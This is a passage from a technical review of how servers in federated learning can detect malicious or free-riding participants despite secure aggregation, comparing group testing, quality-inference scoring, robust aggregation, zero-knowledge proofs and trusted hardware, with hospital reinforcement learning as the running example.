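Suppose also that the tests are perfect, groups A and C fail, and group B passes. Group B's pass clears hospitals 2, 4 and 5, so hospital 1 must have caused group C to fail. Hospital 3's status remains uncertain, because hospital 1 already explains why group A failed. If each hospital had a 10% chance of being malicious before the tests, hospital 3 still has a 10% chance.

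Each hospital belongs to a different combination of groups, so three perfect tests can always identify a single malicious hospital. If several hospitals are malicious, the results become ambiguous. All three groups fail in 24 of the 32 possible combinations of honest and malicious hospitals. When that happens, and each hospital has the same 10% chance of being malicious, there is an 80% probability that hospital 4, which belongs to every group, is malicious. A server that excluded it would therefore exclude an honest hospital 20% of the time.

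Real tests are also sometimes wrong, so FedGT's decoder assumes that each test has a 5% chance of error and uses all the results to calculate how likely each agent is to be malicious.

The groups also weaken privacy, sometimes more than you would expect from their size. Each group above has three members, but subtracting group C's sum from group A's leaves hospital 3's update minus hospital 5's. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the protection is the same as secure aggregation among $r$ agents, where $r$ is the smallest number of agents that remain in any combination of the group sums (2 in this example).

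A designer has to count the final sum as one more group. If the server excluded hospital 1 and then received the sum of the other four updates from the same round, it could subtract group B's sum and obtain hospital 3's update exactly.

### Better models do not prove correct identification

In the main FedGT experiments, 15 agents formed eight groups of four, arranged so that $r$ was 4. The server tested the groups only once during training, using 100 labeled images of its own. It clustered the group models by accuracy and weights, and passed only the groups in the most accurate cluster. These tests were wrong 2% to 5% of the time when malicious agents changed all their labels, and 5% to 20% of the time when they changed only one type of label.

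Xhemrishi and colleagues also simulated the decoder with a 5% test error. Their results imply that it misjudged almost none of the 15 agents when one was malicious, about two when three were, and between four and five when five were. Flagging nobody in the last case would have produced five errors. With five malicious agents, there is up to a 20% chance that every group contains at least one, and FedGT then flags all 15 agents.

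The trained models looked much better than these error counts suggest. In one experiment, five agents labeled their pictures of horses as deer. Without a defense, the shared model mistook 38% of horses for deer. The stricter version of FedGT reduced this to 5.3%, close to the 3.7% with a server that knew which agents were malicious. However, overall accuracy fell from 78.1% without a defense to 76.5%, probably because the server also excluded honest agents and lost their data.

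On ISIC2019, a collection of skin images in which the agents' data differed considerably, FedGT sometimes did better than the server that was given the malicious agents' identities. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute this to FedGT excluding honest agents whose unusual data made the shared model worse. An honest hospital with unusual patients could be wrongly identified as malicious in this way.

### Scoring agents by the rounds they join

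Large federations often invite a random selection of agents to each round, so the server receives sums with different memberships without forming any extra groups. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, use this to score agents. After each round, the server measures the shared model's accuracy on test data and applies three rules:

- If the model improved more than in the previous round, everyone who took part in the current round gains a point.
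- In the same case, everyone who took part in the previous round loses a point.
- If the model became worse, everyone who took part in the current round loses a point.

Suppose accuracy rises by 4 percentage points in the first round, 1 in the second and 3 in the third. After the third round, agents in that round gain a point and agents in the second lose one. A free-rider and an honest agent that each joined only the second round now both have a score of −1. The scores distinguish free-riders from honest agents only after many rounds with different sets of participants.

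Pejó and colleagues trained two types of network on two image datasets for 100 rounds. An agent that reversed its gradients ended 23 to 27 points below the honest average in a federation of five agents with two selected per round, but only 1.4 to 5.0 points below it in a federation of 100 with ten selected per round.

Free-riders were harder to find. Among 25 agents, a single free-rider that sent zeros scored 0.0 to 6.6 points below the honest average. Among 100 agents, it scored above the honest average in two of the four combinations of dataset and network. Each agent in the larger federation takes part in about ten of 100 rounds, so chance can easily change its score by a few points.

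Pejó and colleagues describe the method as a privacy leak that also has useful applications. They note that inviting every agent to every round would stop the leak, and so would differential privacy that protects an agent's whole contribution, but its noise would greatly reduce accuracy.

### Combining the two methods

Quality inference has nothing to compare when every participant joins every round, as would probably happen in a federation of ten hospitals. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) solves this by applying quality inference's scoring rules to FedGT's groups. The server compares each group's model with those of the other groups in the same round and in neighboring rounds. The paper also extends FedGT by repeating its tests in every round, with different groups each time, and adding up the evidence.

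They trained image classifiers with 15 agents for 20 rounds. Between one and seven agents were attackers that replaced every label in their data with the next one. They measured detection with the F1 score, as the free-rider experiments did:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of attackers that the detector flags, $FP$ the number of honest agents it flags and $FN$ the number of attackers it misses. With five attackers, a detector that catches four and wrongly flags one honest agent scores $8/10 = 0.8$. One that flags all 15 agents scores $10/20 = 0.5$.

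The table shows average scores over ten runs on CIFAR-10. The cosine method, which compares each agent's model with the shared one, requires access to individual updates, so it serves as a baseline without privacy protection.

| Attackers | Similar data: quality inference | Similar data: group testing | Different data: quality inference | Different data: group testing | Different data: cosine | Flagging everyone |
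|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

When the agents had similar data, both private methods found nearly all attackers with few false accusations. When the agents had different mixes of image classes, quality inference still scored 0.84 with five attackers, but group testing did no better than flagging everyone. Quality inference also beat the cosine method on these data, even though the cosine method had access to every agent's model. When honest agents' data differ, measuring whether a model works seems more reliable than measuring whether it resembles the others.

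The results for skin images were similar. With five attackers, quality inference scored 0.91, group testing 0.61 and the cosine method 0.89. With a single attacker, the cosine method had a perfect score and quality inference scored 0.88.

Much of this success came from repeated testing. With five attackers and similar data, a single round of testing gave scores of only 0.74 for quality inference and 0.58 for group testing, even in the best round. Scores also varied widely between runs. With different data, the standard deviation of quality inference's score was 0.22 for five attackers and 0.36 for one.

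The attackers in this study corrupted all of their labels in every round, which made them easier to notice. *Detect & Score* includes no free-riders. It also includes no federation in which everyone was honest, so the scores do not measure how often the methods would accuse someone in that case.

### Why repeated groups can weaken privacy

FedGT chooses its groups so that the server cannot isolate one agent's model within a round. *Detect & Score* warns that this protection may weaken when the server tests different groups in successive rounds. Near convergence, an agent's model hardly changes from one round to the next, so the server can combine sums from two rounds almost as if they came from one.

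With eight groups, the server has eight equations for 15 unknown models. A second round with different groups adds eight more. If the models stayed exactly the same, 16 equations could be enough to solve for all 15.

Using the same groups every time would avoid the extra equations, but in the experiments, repeating group tests with the same groups did not improve detection. The study leaves open how to design groups that remain safe over many rounds.

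Reinforcement learning may offer some protection because honest gradients vary between rounds, even near convergence. Combining sums from many rounds would therefore reveal an agent's average gradient more easily than any single update. That average could still reveal, for example, that one hospital's patients respond unusually to a treatment.

### Asking agents to evaluate one another

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but each agent still knows its own. An agent can subtract its update from the new shared model to test what the others achieved without it, or add only its update to the old model to test what it would have achieved alone. Pejó, Biczók and Ács proposed in 2021 that agents use these comparisons to score contributions. They warned that agents could cheat when scoring themselves, and that agents with different data may disagree about what counts as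 an improvement, so their evaluations might not distinguish a malicious update from an honest one based on unusual data.

*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) addresses the cheating with a score called Everybody-Else, in which each agent's credit comes only from the other agents' measurements. Suppose hospital A sends a zero update, hospital B's update is worth 1 and hospital C's is worth 2. B can only measure A and C together, and C can only measure A and B together. The resulting scores are 0.75 for A, 1 for B and 1.25 for C, so the free-rider receives a quarter of the credit.

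Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept this weakness in exchange for resistance to manipulation. They argue that real free-riders would disguise their updates instead of sending zeros. But agents can lower one another's scores by reporting false measurements, and this can raise the liar's own share because the scores must add up to the total. If A reports that B and C contributed nothing, A's score doubles to 1.5, half of the total. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest replacing the average of the reports with a median, which could help in larger federations. It makes no difference with three hospitals, because each has only two evaluators and the median of two numbers is their average.

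In each of ten runs of a detection test, one of nine agents trained on false labels and the other eight had similar, correct data. Everybody-Else gave the attacker the lowest score in more runs than the simpler leave-one-out method did. Some agent will have the lowest score even when there is no attacker, so a server that did not know whether there was one would also need a threshold, which this experiment does not provide.

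These scores normally require test data that all agents accept. Pejó and Jaramillo Velez describe a version that avoids this requirement by having each hospital use its own data, but this brings back the problem of honest disagreement. Pejó, Biczok and Frank found in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2025) that poisoned updates can also substantially distort contribution scores.

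### Testing a policy takes many episodes

Nobody appears to have tried group testing or quality inference in a reinforcement learning federation. The main obstacle is that policies are harder to test than classifiers. A server can run eight image classifiers on the same 100 images in moments, but to test a policy it has to run it in a simulator or in trials and add up the rewards. Those totals vary between episodes even when the policy stays the same.

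Suppose that returns have a standard deviation of $s$ and that the server wants to detect a drop of $\Delta$ in the average return between two policies. If it accepts 5% false positives and wants to detect 90% of such drops, the number of episodes it needs for each policy is about

$$n\approx\frac{2s^2\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{\Delta^2}\approx 17\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

| Drop in average return | Episodes needed for each policy |
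|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 17 |
| 0.5 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 430 |
| 0.1 | 1,700 |
| 0.05 | 6,900 |

In the sepsis example, let the return be 1 if a patient survives and 0 otherwise. Suppose 80% of patients survive under a good policy, and a malicious hospital lowers this to 78% for its group. The standard deviation is 0.4, so the drop is only 0.05 standard deviations, and the server needs about 6,900 patients per policy to detect it. Testing eight groups would take about 55,000 patients, but ten hospitals with 100 patients each treat only 1,000 in a training round, so the server would have to use a simulator.

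Free-riders would be even harder to detect. In a group of four, one zero update shortens the group's step by a quarter. If a full step raises the average return by 0.1 standard deviations, the free-rider reduces that gain by about 0.025 standard deviations, which takes roughly 27,000 episodes per policy to detect. The reduction is even smaller near convergence, where a full step has almost no effect on the return.

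With a simulator, the server can reduce these numbers by testing every policy on the same simulated patients and random events. If the returns of two policies then have a correlation of 0.9, the server needs only a tenth as many episodes. It could also let each group train separately for several rounds, much as in the voting ensemble, so that the differences grow. But if the groups overlap, each agent would have to train several policies at once.

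Quality inference needs even more episodes than group testing for the same precision. It compares one round's improvement with the previous one, which involves three policies instead of two. If $\hat J_t$ is the measured return after round $t$, the difference is

$$(\hat J_t-\hat J_{t-1})-(\hat J_{t-1}-\hat J_{t-2})=\hat J_t-2\hat J_{t-1}+\hat J_{t-2}.$$

If each policy is evaluated over $n$ episodes and the return of a single episode has variance $s^2$, the difference between two consecutive improvements has variance $6s^2/n$, three times that of a simple comparison between two policies. The scoring rules also assume that improvements normally shrink as training continues. In reinforcement learning, a policy may make little progress for a long time and then improve suddenly when an agent discovers a better strategy. Honest agents in the round before the discovery would then lose a point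 through bad luck.

### Model accuracy with noise and robust aggregation

Several experiments combine differential privacy with robust aggregation, but most measure only whether the shared model works. *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) simulated 20 banks or hospitals, five of which reversed their updates and doubled their length. The data were synthetic, with about 70% in one class and 30% in the other. In the table, F1 measures how well the model recognizes the rarer class, not how well malicious agents are identified.

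| Aggregation | Attack | Privacy noise | Accuracy | F1 for the rarer class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No | No | 0.841 | 0.722 |
| Average | Yes | No | 0.677 | 0.030 |
| Average | Yes | Yes | 0.663 | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | No | 0.767 | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | Yes | 0.651 | 0.119 |

The trimmed mean recovered part of the lost performance, but the noise then removed most of that gain. Always predicting the common class would give an accuracy of about 0.70, which is higher than the combined method's.

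Each agent's noise was also weak by the standards of formal privacy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 times the clipping limit. On the privacy scale of Dong and colleagues, replacing a maximum-length update with zero would give the server a $\mu$ of 5 in a single round, well above the 3 that they call basically non-private. Stronger privacy would require more noise, and the trimmed mean's advantage over plain averaging narrowed as Nayak increased the noise.

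Poor results under noise can also come from too high a learning rate, even when they look like a basic conflict between privacy and robustness. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, trained ten agents to recognize attacks in network traffic, using differential privacy and median aggregation. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the model's F1 score rose from 0.007 to 0.738 when they chose a smaller learning rate to suit the noise.

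Rare attacks remained hard to recognize. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the tuned model recognized 52.5% of one rare type and 20% of another (one of five examples), with or without malicious agents. So noise can erase a rare but important pattern even when no agent is malicious. For hospitals, that pattern might be how an uncommon group of patients responds to treatment.

When agents add the noise themselves, a small minority of them can do serious damage. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that at $\varepsilon = 0.75$, attacks by 5% to 10% of agents were highly effective against two such systems despite robust aggregation. A third system trained stably at $\varepsilon = 0.674$ but failed at 0.673, so an operator may get little warning before noise makes a model unusable.

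### Identification as noise grows or signals disappear

Far fewer experiments measure whether the server can still identify individual agents. For free-riders, the clearest example is still *FRIDA*, where noise made the canary tests ineffective. For malicious updates, *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) compares the shares of malicious and honest updates that pass a filter, and finds that several filters can still detect attackers that omit the required noise.

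*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) measured the effect of giving the server less information about each agent. The server used reinforcement learning to decide how much to trust each of ten agents, but the agents were jointly training an image classifier. At first the server had three signals per agent: the update's direction, its length and its effect on accuracy. Palit then removed signals to imitate secure aggregation.

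The study measures detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious agent looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Signals available | Model accuracy | Success rate of the attack | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, length and effect on accuracy | 62.3% | 42.8% | 0.55 |
| Direction and length | 62.4% | 45.4% | 0.48 |
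| Direction only | 62.2% | 47.0% | 0.48 |

Detection using all three signals was barely better than guessing, and detection using fewer was no better. Model accuracy did not change, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed both the failed detection and the attack, which planted a hidden response to a particular image pattern. Real secure aggregation would also hide the direction of each agent's update, leaving the server with even less information.

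## Checking a hidden update with cryptography or trusted hardware

Secure aggregation hides an agent's update from the server, but the agent can still prove facts about it, such as that its norm is small enough, that it lies near most of the other updates, or that the agent computed it with the prescribed formula. The equal-sums argument does not rule out these checks, because they give the server more than a sum. Researchers developed nearly all of these checks for supervised learning, but the cryptography works on any list of numbers, including policy gradients.

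### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) lists three properties it must have. Completeness means an honest agent can always prove a true statement. Soundness means a dishonest agent has practically no chance of proving a false one. Zero knowledge means the server learns only that the statement is true.

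The agent first sends a commitment, which hides a number and prevents the agent from changing it later. With a suitable type of commitment, the server can combine commitments to 5 and 7 into a commitment to 12 without learning either number. This ties the agent's proof to the numbers that enter the sum, so the agent can't prove something about one update and submit another.

An honest agent that follows the protocol always passes the check, so the false positive rate is zero apart from software faults, which no statistical detector can match. But the check shows only whether the agent met the stated condition, so its usefulness depends on which condition is practical for the server to check.

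### Proofs that an update is short

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) combines secure aggregation with proofs that an update stays within a limit $B$. The limit can apply to each entry or to the length of the whole update.

Checking an update's length takes extra care because the cryptography uses numbers that wrap around. Suppose they wrap at 100 and the maximum length is 5, so the squares of the entries may add up to at most 25. The squares in an update of (10, 3) add up to 109, which wraps to 9, so the update would pass although it is about twice as long as allowed. The agent therefore also has to prove that each entry is small enough that the sum of squares cannot wrap.

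A free-rider can pass a limit on length by sending an update of zero, which has length zero. A harmful update of ordinary length also passes, such as the reversed one from the hospital that swapped its two patients' returns. Since $\lVert -g\rVert=\lVert g\rVert$, any limit that accepts the honest update also accepts the reversed one. Adding a minimum length would help little, because a free-rider could send random numbers scaled to any length. It would also reject an honest hospital whose update is zero because its returns all equal the baseline.

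Limiting the length of updates reduces the damage one agent can do. With plain averaging over ten hospitals, an update no longer than $B$ contributes at most $B/10$ to the average. Lycklama and colleagues tested length limits on image classifiers with 30 or 40 agents per round. Without a limit, one malicious agent could send a greatly enlarged update and make the model mislabel a chosen kind of image after a single round. A suitable limit prevented this, even when attackers used three methods that took the limit into account.

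Persistent attacks on rare images still worked. When a malicious agent took part in every round, the model mislabeled half of the targeted images after 75 rounds for handwritten digits and 500 rounds for photographs. Similar attacks on common images succeeded less than 10% of the time. Honest agents had few of the rare images, so their updates did little to correct the error. A malicious hospital might likewise corrupt the treatment of a rare group of patients without exceeding the limit.

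The server also has to choose the limit $B$ without seeing the updates. Honest updates get shorter as training converges, so a fixed limit becomes too loose. Lycklama and colleagues propose that agents report the lengths of their updates and that the server set the limit at 1.5 times the median. A minority of false reports cannot push the median beyond the range of honest lengths. Policy gradients can vary a lot from batch to batch, so reinforcement learning might need a looser limit.

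The table shows the cost for an update with 262,000 entries when the agent has a fast 16-processor machine.

| What the agent proves | Agent's computing time | Server's time per agent | Upload per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole update | 157 s | 19–20 s | 75 MB |
| Limit on every entry | 154 s | 19–20 s | 51 MB |
| Limit on a random sample of entries | 9 s | 3 s | about 51 MB |

An unprotected update of this size takes up about 1 MB. The full proofs took eight to nine minutes on a small machine with two processors.

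Sampling works because the server picks the entries after the agent has committed to all of them. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a harmful update exceeds the limit in at least 0.5% of its entries. Since $0.995^{3675}\approx 10^{-8}$, a sample of about 3,700 entries would miss such an update about once in 100 million cases. An update that exceeds the limit in only a few entries would usually go undetected. Sampling also can't replace the full check of an update's length, because a single huge entry can make the sum of squares wrap around.

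Reinforcement learning policies are often much smaller than these models. For an update with about 8,000 entries, the agent took 5.5 seconds to prove that every entry was within a limit, and the server took 0.6 seconds to check the proof. Ten hospitals whose rounds last for days could easily accommodate these delays.

### Faster checks and their conditions

In RoFL, an agent that sends inconsistent masks can force the server to abandon a round. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) prevents this. Each agent encrypts its update and splits the much shorter key among a randomly chosen committee of agents. The agent also proves that it did this correctly and that its update is within the limits. The server drops every agent whose proof fails. The committee then adds up its shares of the remaining keys, and the server uses the total to decrypt only the sum of the updates. Dishonest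 agents can then affect the result only by choosing false values within the limits.

In Armadillo, an agent needs 1.1 seconds of computation and uploads 166 kilobytes for an update with about 1,000 entries. For about 16,000 entries, it needs 15 seconds and uploads 660 kilobytes. A simulated round with 1,000 agents took 37 to 55 seconds, most of which the server spent waiting for replies. Large models are outside Armadillo's scope, and a federation of ten hospitals could not use it because it needs a committee of 512 agents. Its privacy guarantee also holds only if the server follows the protocol.

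Two servers can check an update's length much faster than one. In *ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023), each agent splits every entry of its update into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each server. With numbers that wrap at 100, an entry of 5 might become 40 and 65. The servers then compute the squared length together without either seeing the update. For the models tested, ELSA was 146 to 305 times faster than RoFL.

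ELSA keeps updates private as long as one of its two servers is honest, but a dishonest server can falsify both the length check and the sum. *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) adds authentication codes that expose such tampering. This increases the running time by 25% to 79% when the dishonest server does not also collude with agents. Neither system protects updates if the two servers collude. Based on discussions with companies, Lycklama and colleagues report that organizations have struggled to set up independent servers.

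### Running a robust filter on secret-shared updates

A length check can be run on each update separately, but a robust filter has to compare updates. Agents can compare them themselves using secret shares, which are pieces of an update that individually reveal nothing. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) presents such a protocol for agents with different data. The protocol averages each update with its nearest neighbors to make honest updates more alike, then applies a robust rule.

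Suppose five hospitals have single-number updates of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and at most one hospital is Byzantine. The protocol then works as follows:

1. Each hospital hides its update in a straight line with a random slope. The hospital with update 3 might choose a slope of 5 and distribute the values 8, 13, 18, 23 and 28, one per hospital. The hospital with update 1 might choose a slope of 2 and distribute 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. (The real protocol uses numbers that wrap around, so one value reveals nothing about the update.) Further checks expose a hospital whose values do not lie on a line.
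2. Each hospital subtracts one of its two values from the other and squares the result. This gives 25, 64, 121, 196 and 289. The hospitals also add shared random values that hide everything except the distance between the two updates.
3. The server fits a parabola to the five results and reads off its value at zero, which is 4, the squared distance between 3 and 1. It can do this even if one hospital sends a false result. It repeats the calculation for every pair.
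4. For each hospital, the server selects the four closest updates, including the hospital's own. The hospitals with updates 0 to 3 all get the selection 0, 1, 2 and 3. The hospital with update 10 gets 10, 3, 2 and 1.
5. The server retrieves the sum of each selection with a technique that hides from the hospitals which updates it selected. The hospitals first add a random number that the server does not know, so it receives only a masked sum.
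6. The server splits each masked sum into new shares and sends them to the hospitals.
7. The hospitals remove the mask from their shares. They now hold shares of the true sums, which neither they nor the server can read.
8. The hospitals compute the distances between these sums as before. The server picks the sum that lies closest to the others, and the hospitals reveal only that one. It is 6, for an average of 1.5.

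In this example, the result is the average of the first four hospitals. The result would be the same if the fifth hospital were honest but had unusual patients, so hiding the updates does not remove the filter's false positives.

The protocol requires

$$n>\max\{3b,\;2(z+b)\},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $b$ is the maximum number of Byzantine agents, and $z$ is the number that may pool their information to spy on others. Ten hospitals could tolerate three Byzantine members if no two hospitals pooled information, or two if up to two did. The server must not collude with any hospital.

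Egger and Bitar tested the method by training a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters across 40 agents, ten of them Byzantine. The agents had very different mixes of digits. The table shows each run's best accuracy, averaged over five runs. Krum keeps one update, and Multi-Krum combines several.

| Attack | Krum | Krum with neighbor averaging | Multi-Krum | Multi-Krum with neighbor averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
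| Small coordinated changes | 74.0% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| Updates against the honest average | 23.5% | 52.2% | 45.5% | 60.0% |
| Reversed updates | 45.5% | 61.5% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
| False labels | 62.1% | 89.7% | 87.1% | 89.3% |

Two earlier private protocols, BREA and ByzSecAgg, use Multi-Krum without neighbor averaging. The new protocol therefore improves on them substantially against two of the attacks, but its accuracy under those attacks is still only about 60%.

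The data each agent sends grows with $dn^2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of agents. With 10,000 parameters, each of ten hospitals would send on the order of a million numbers per round, and each of 1,000 agents would send on the order of ten billion. Egger and Bitar report no running times.

Agents can reduce communication by sending a few measurements instead of a whole gradient. Each measurement shows how an agent's loss changes when the model shifts in a random direction that all agents share. In a test with 15 agents, three of them Byzantine, each agent sent five numbers per round to fine-tune a language model with 355 million parameters. In reinforcement learning, agents would have to measure changes in return, and return is noisy even when the policy stays the same.

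The protocol shows the server the distances between updates. In the example, these distances and the final average narrow the five updates down to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 or their mirror image, 3, 2, 1, 0 and −7. With thousands of parameters, the distances leave far more possibilities open. The distances can also expose careless free-riders, because the distance between two agents that both send zero is exactly zero, but small random changes to their updates would hide them.

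RFLPA, Mai and colleagues' system that gives the server a trust score for each agent, reduces communication and computation by more than 75% compared with BREA. However, it is vulnerable to free-riders because the server sends its reference update to the agents at the start of each round. An agent could return a copy of that update and get the highest possible score.

### Finding a median by counting

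*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes a private median without a server. Small committees of agents ask every agent whether its value is at most some number, and count the hidden answers. Suppose five hospitals have the updates 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. One hospital answers yes when the number is 0, and four answer yes when it is 8, so the median, which is the third-smallest update, lies between 0 and 8. Each further question halves the range. The hospital with update 10 has no more influence on the median than if its update were 4.

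Each answer $b$ must be 0 or 1, and the committee checks this by computing $b(1-b)$ on the shares. The result is 0 only for a valid answer, so a dishonest agent can change each count by at most one. The protocol tolerates Byzantine agents if they make up less than a quarter of the federation.

The committees add privacy noise to the counts, so the agents don't have to add it to their own updates, which avoids much of the earlier conflict between noise and robust aggregation. In a test with 11,850 agents, 24% of them Byzantine, and $\varepsilon=100$, the model reached 63.1% accuracy under one attack. When agents noised their own updates, the better of two robust rules reached 16.0%. But an $\varepsilon$ of 100 gives very weak privacy, and the median remains vulnerable when honest agents differ. In a test without noise on handwritten digits, accuracy under the same attack fell from 93% to 18%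 when the data varied much more between agents.

Touat and colleagues ran these accuracy tests without the cryptography and separately calculated how much data it would make agents exchange. With 1,000 agents, 10% of them Byzantine, the busiest agent would send and receive 392 gigabytes to find the median of a single parameter. With a million agents, it would send and receive 1.99 terabytes. This traffic grows slowly with the size of the federation, but it is far too high for a policy with 10,000 parameters, which needs 10,000 medians per round.

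### Proofs that an agent followed the training procedure

A stronger proof covers how the update was calculated. A hospital could commit to its trajectories and then prove that applying the REINFORCE formula to them gives its update. This would prevent it from passing off random numbers, a reversed gradient or an unjustified zero update as the result. *Modular Federated Learning* suggests that agents could use zero-knowledge proofs to show a minimum amount of computation before they receive updates.

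The main obstacle is the work these checks require. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) lists the correct execution of a training step among the statements that agents can prove, but notes that practical systems tend to use lightweight statements to limit the agents' work.

RoFL's measurements allow a rough estimate of how long the proof would take in the hospital example. A batch of 100 patients who each stay 72 hours has 7,200 hourly steps. With 10,000 parameters and about three multiplications per parameter and step, computing the gradient takes 216 million multiplications. RoFL's 5.5-second proof covers 8,192 eight-bit entries, or about 65,000 bits. If proving one multiplication takes as long as checking one bit, proving the whole gradient would take about five hours. Hospitals could tolerate that if a round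 lasts for days, but a robot that sends updates every few minutes could not. For a model with a billion parameters and the same number of steps, the estimated time is 100,000 times as long.

The actual time depends heavily on the proof system. Lycklama and colleagues found that three alternatives to their specialized length proof took between 208 seconds and 4.7 hours for the same 8,192 entries. But proof systems designed for neural networks may be much faster than the estimate above, because they can exploit the regular structure of matrix multiplication.

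A server could also save work by checking a random sample of trajectories. The hospital would commit to the gradient of each trajectory, and the server would then choose 20 of the 100 for a full proof. If ten of the gradients were wrong, the sample would include at least one about 90% of the time. The server would miss a single wrong gradient 80% of the time, so it would need to limit the length of each trajectory's gradient.

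A proof can also cover privacy noise. The hospital would show that it clipped its gradients and generated the noise from a random number that it could not choose alone. This would prevent the attack analyzed by Cheu and colleagues, in which dishonest agents gain extra influence by skipping the required randomization.

In proof of learning, an older approach that does not use zero-knowledge proofs, the agent saves intermediate versions of its model during training. A verifier then repeats some of the training steps to check that they lead from one version to the next. The verifier needs the training data to do this, so the agent can't keep the data private. The verifier also has to accept small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different processors. Dishonest agents can exploit this tolerance by submitting invented records, which in some cases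 take less work to produce than honest training.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in isolation from the rest of the machine, in an area called a trusted execution environment. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. A server that trusts the manufacturer's keys can then check that an agent ran the prescribed training code. Running the code this way usually takes far less computation than producing a zero-knowledge proof of the same training step, because the processor executes the code directly.

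The server can use such hardware too. Agents would encrypt their updates so that only an attested program could read them. Inside the protected area, the program could compare individual updates, keep records over many rounds and release only the combined result. It could therefore run any detector that needs individual updates without exposing those updates to the server's operator. Flags would still reveal something about the flagged agents, and the detectors would make the same errors as before.

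The guarantee depends on the hardware as well as on mathematics. Other programs on the same machine may infer secrets from timing or memory access, and people with physical access have extracted attestation keys from processors. Physical access is a particular problem when checking agents, because a dishonest agent owns the machine used to check it. An attestation also does not show that the program is free of errors or that its input is true.

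### The environment lies outside the proof

Even a perfect proof of training establishes only a limited statement. If $c$ is the hospital's commitment, $\theta$ the policy and $G$ the prescribed gradient formula, the hospital proves that it knows trajectories $\tau$ such that

$$c=\mathrm{Com}(\tau)\quad\text{and}\quad g=G(\theta,\tau).$$

Invented trajectories and falsified rewards satisfy this statement as well as real ones do, even when the calculation runs on trusted hardware. Supervised learning has the same problem with false labels, but reinforcement learning needs new trajectories in every round.

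This matters even more for low-effort updates. A hospital can compute a small policy's gradient in seconds or minutes, but it takes days to treat 100 patients and record the results. A proof of training therefore confirms the computation, while a free-rider would rather skip the clinical work. If a hospital invents 100 plausible patients, it does as much computation for the proof as an honest hospital but none of the clinical work.

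Signed sensor data would narrow this gap. A blood-pressure monitor could sign each reading with a secret key and add the time and a serial number. The hospital could then prove that its trajectories contain only signed readings, without revealing them. The time would show whether a reading predates the current policy, and the serial number would show whether the hospital had already used it.

A signature shows which device produced a reading, but not that the device measured a real patient. If an attacker feeds false signals to the device's sensors, as in the scenario of Ma, Rathi and Etesami, the device signs false readings with a valid key. Many parts of a patient's record, such as a doctor's assessment, do not come from a sensor. The hospital itself often records the outcome that determines the reward. An outside body, such as a national death register, could sign some outcomes, but it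 would not have a record of the patient's treatments.

A hospital can also mislead by choosing which genuine records to report. If it treats 200 patients and reports only the half with the higher returns, every signature is valid, but the reported average is 0.8 standard deviations too high, assuming returns follow a bell curve. The hospital can also change the direction of the gradient by selecting different kinds of outcomes for different treatments. To prevent this, it would have to register each patient before treatment and account for every missing record. Some records would still be missing for honest reasons, such as a broken sensor or a patient's transfer to another hospital.

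Committed random seeds stop a hospital from picking actions to suit its purpose. The hospital commits to a random number, the server then sends one of its own, and the two together determine all the random draws for the round. If the policy gives three treatments probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a draw of 0.62 selects the second. The hospital can prove that its recorded actions follow from these draws and the recorded states, but it can still invent the states and rewards. In a real hospital, doctors would also sometimes have good reasons to override the policy, and the proof would then fail for an honest hospital.

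Simulated environments allow a more complete check. If a simulator is deterministic apart from its random draws, then the policy, starting state and seed determine the entire trajectory, including the rewards. An agent could prove cryptographically that it ran the simulator correctly, or run it on trusted hardware. The seed must come partly from the server, or the agent could try many seeds and report only the trajectories that suit it.

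If the simulator is public, the server can generate the same trajectories itself, so the trajectories contain no private experience to protect. If a hospital builds a private simulator from its patients' records, an attestation can show that the simulator's code ran as intended, but not that the records are accurate.

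## What operators of real systems can observe

Operators of real federations have published little about how well they detect low-effort or malicious updates. The best-documented large system trains language models for phone keyboards, and most reinforcement learning federations exist only in simulation.

### Are there reinforcement learning federations outside simulation?

Surveys name many applications of federated reinforcement learning, but few of the examples are working systems. *Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) covers edge computing, communication networks, control and attack detection. The studies it describes on caching content and managing access to mobile networks mostly report simulation results. In one exception, researchers tested collision avoidance on physical robotic cars, but only as an experiment.

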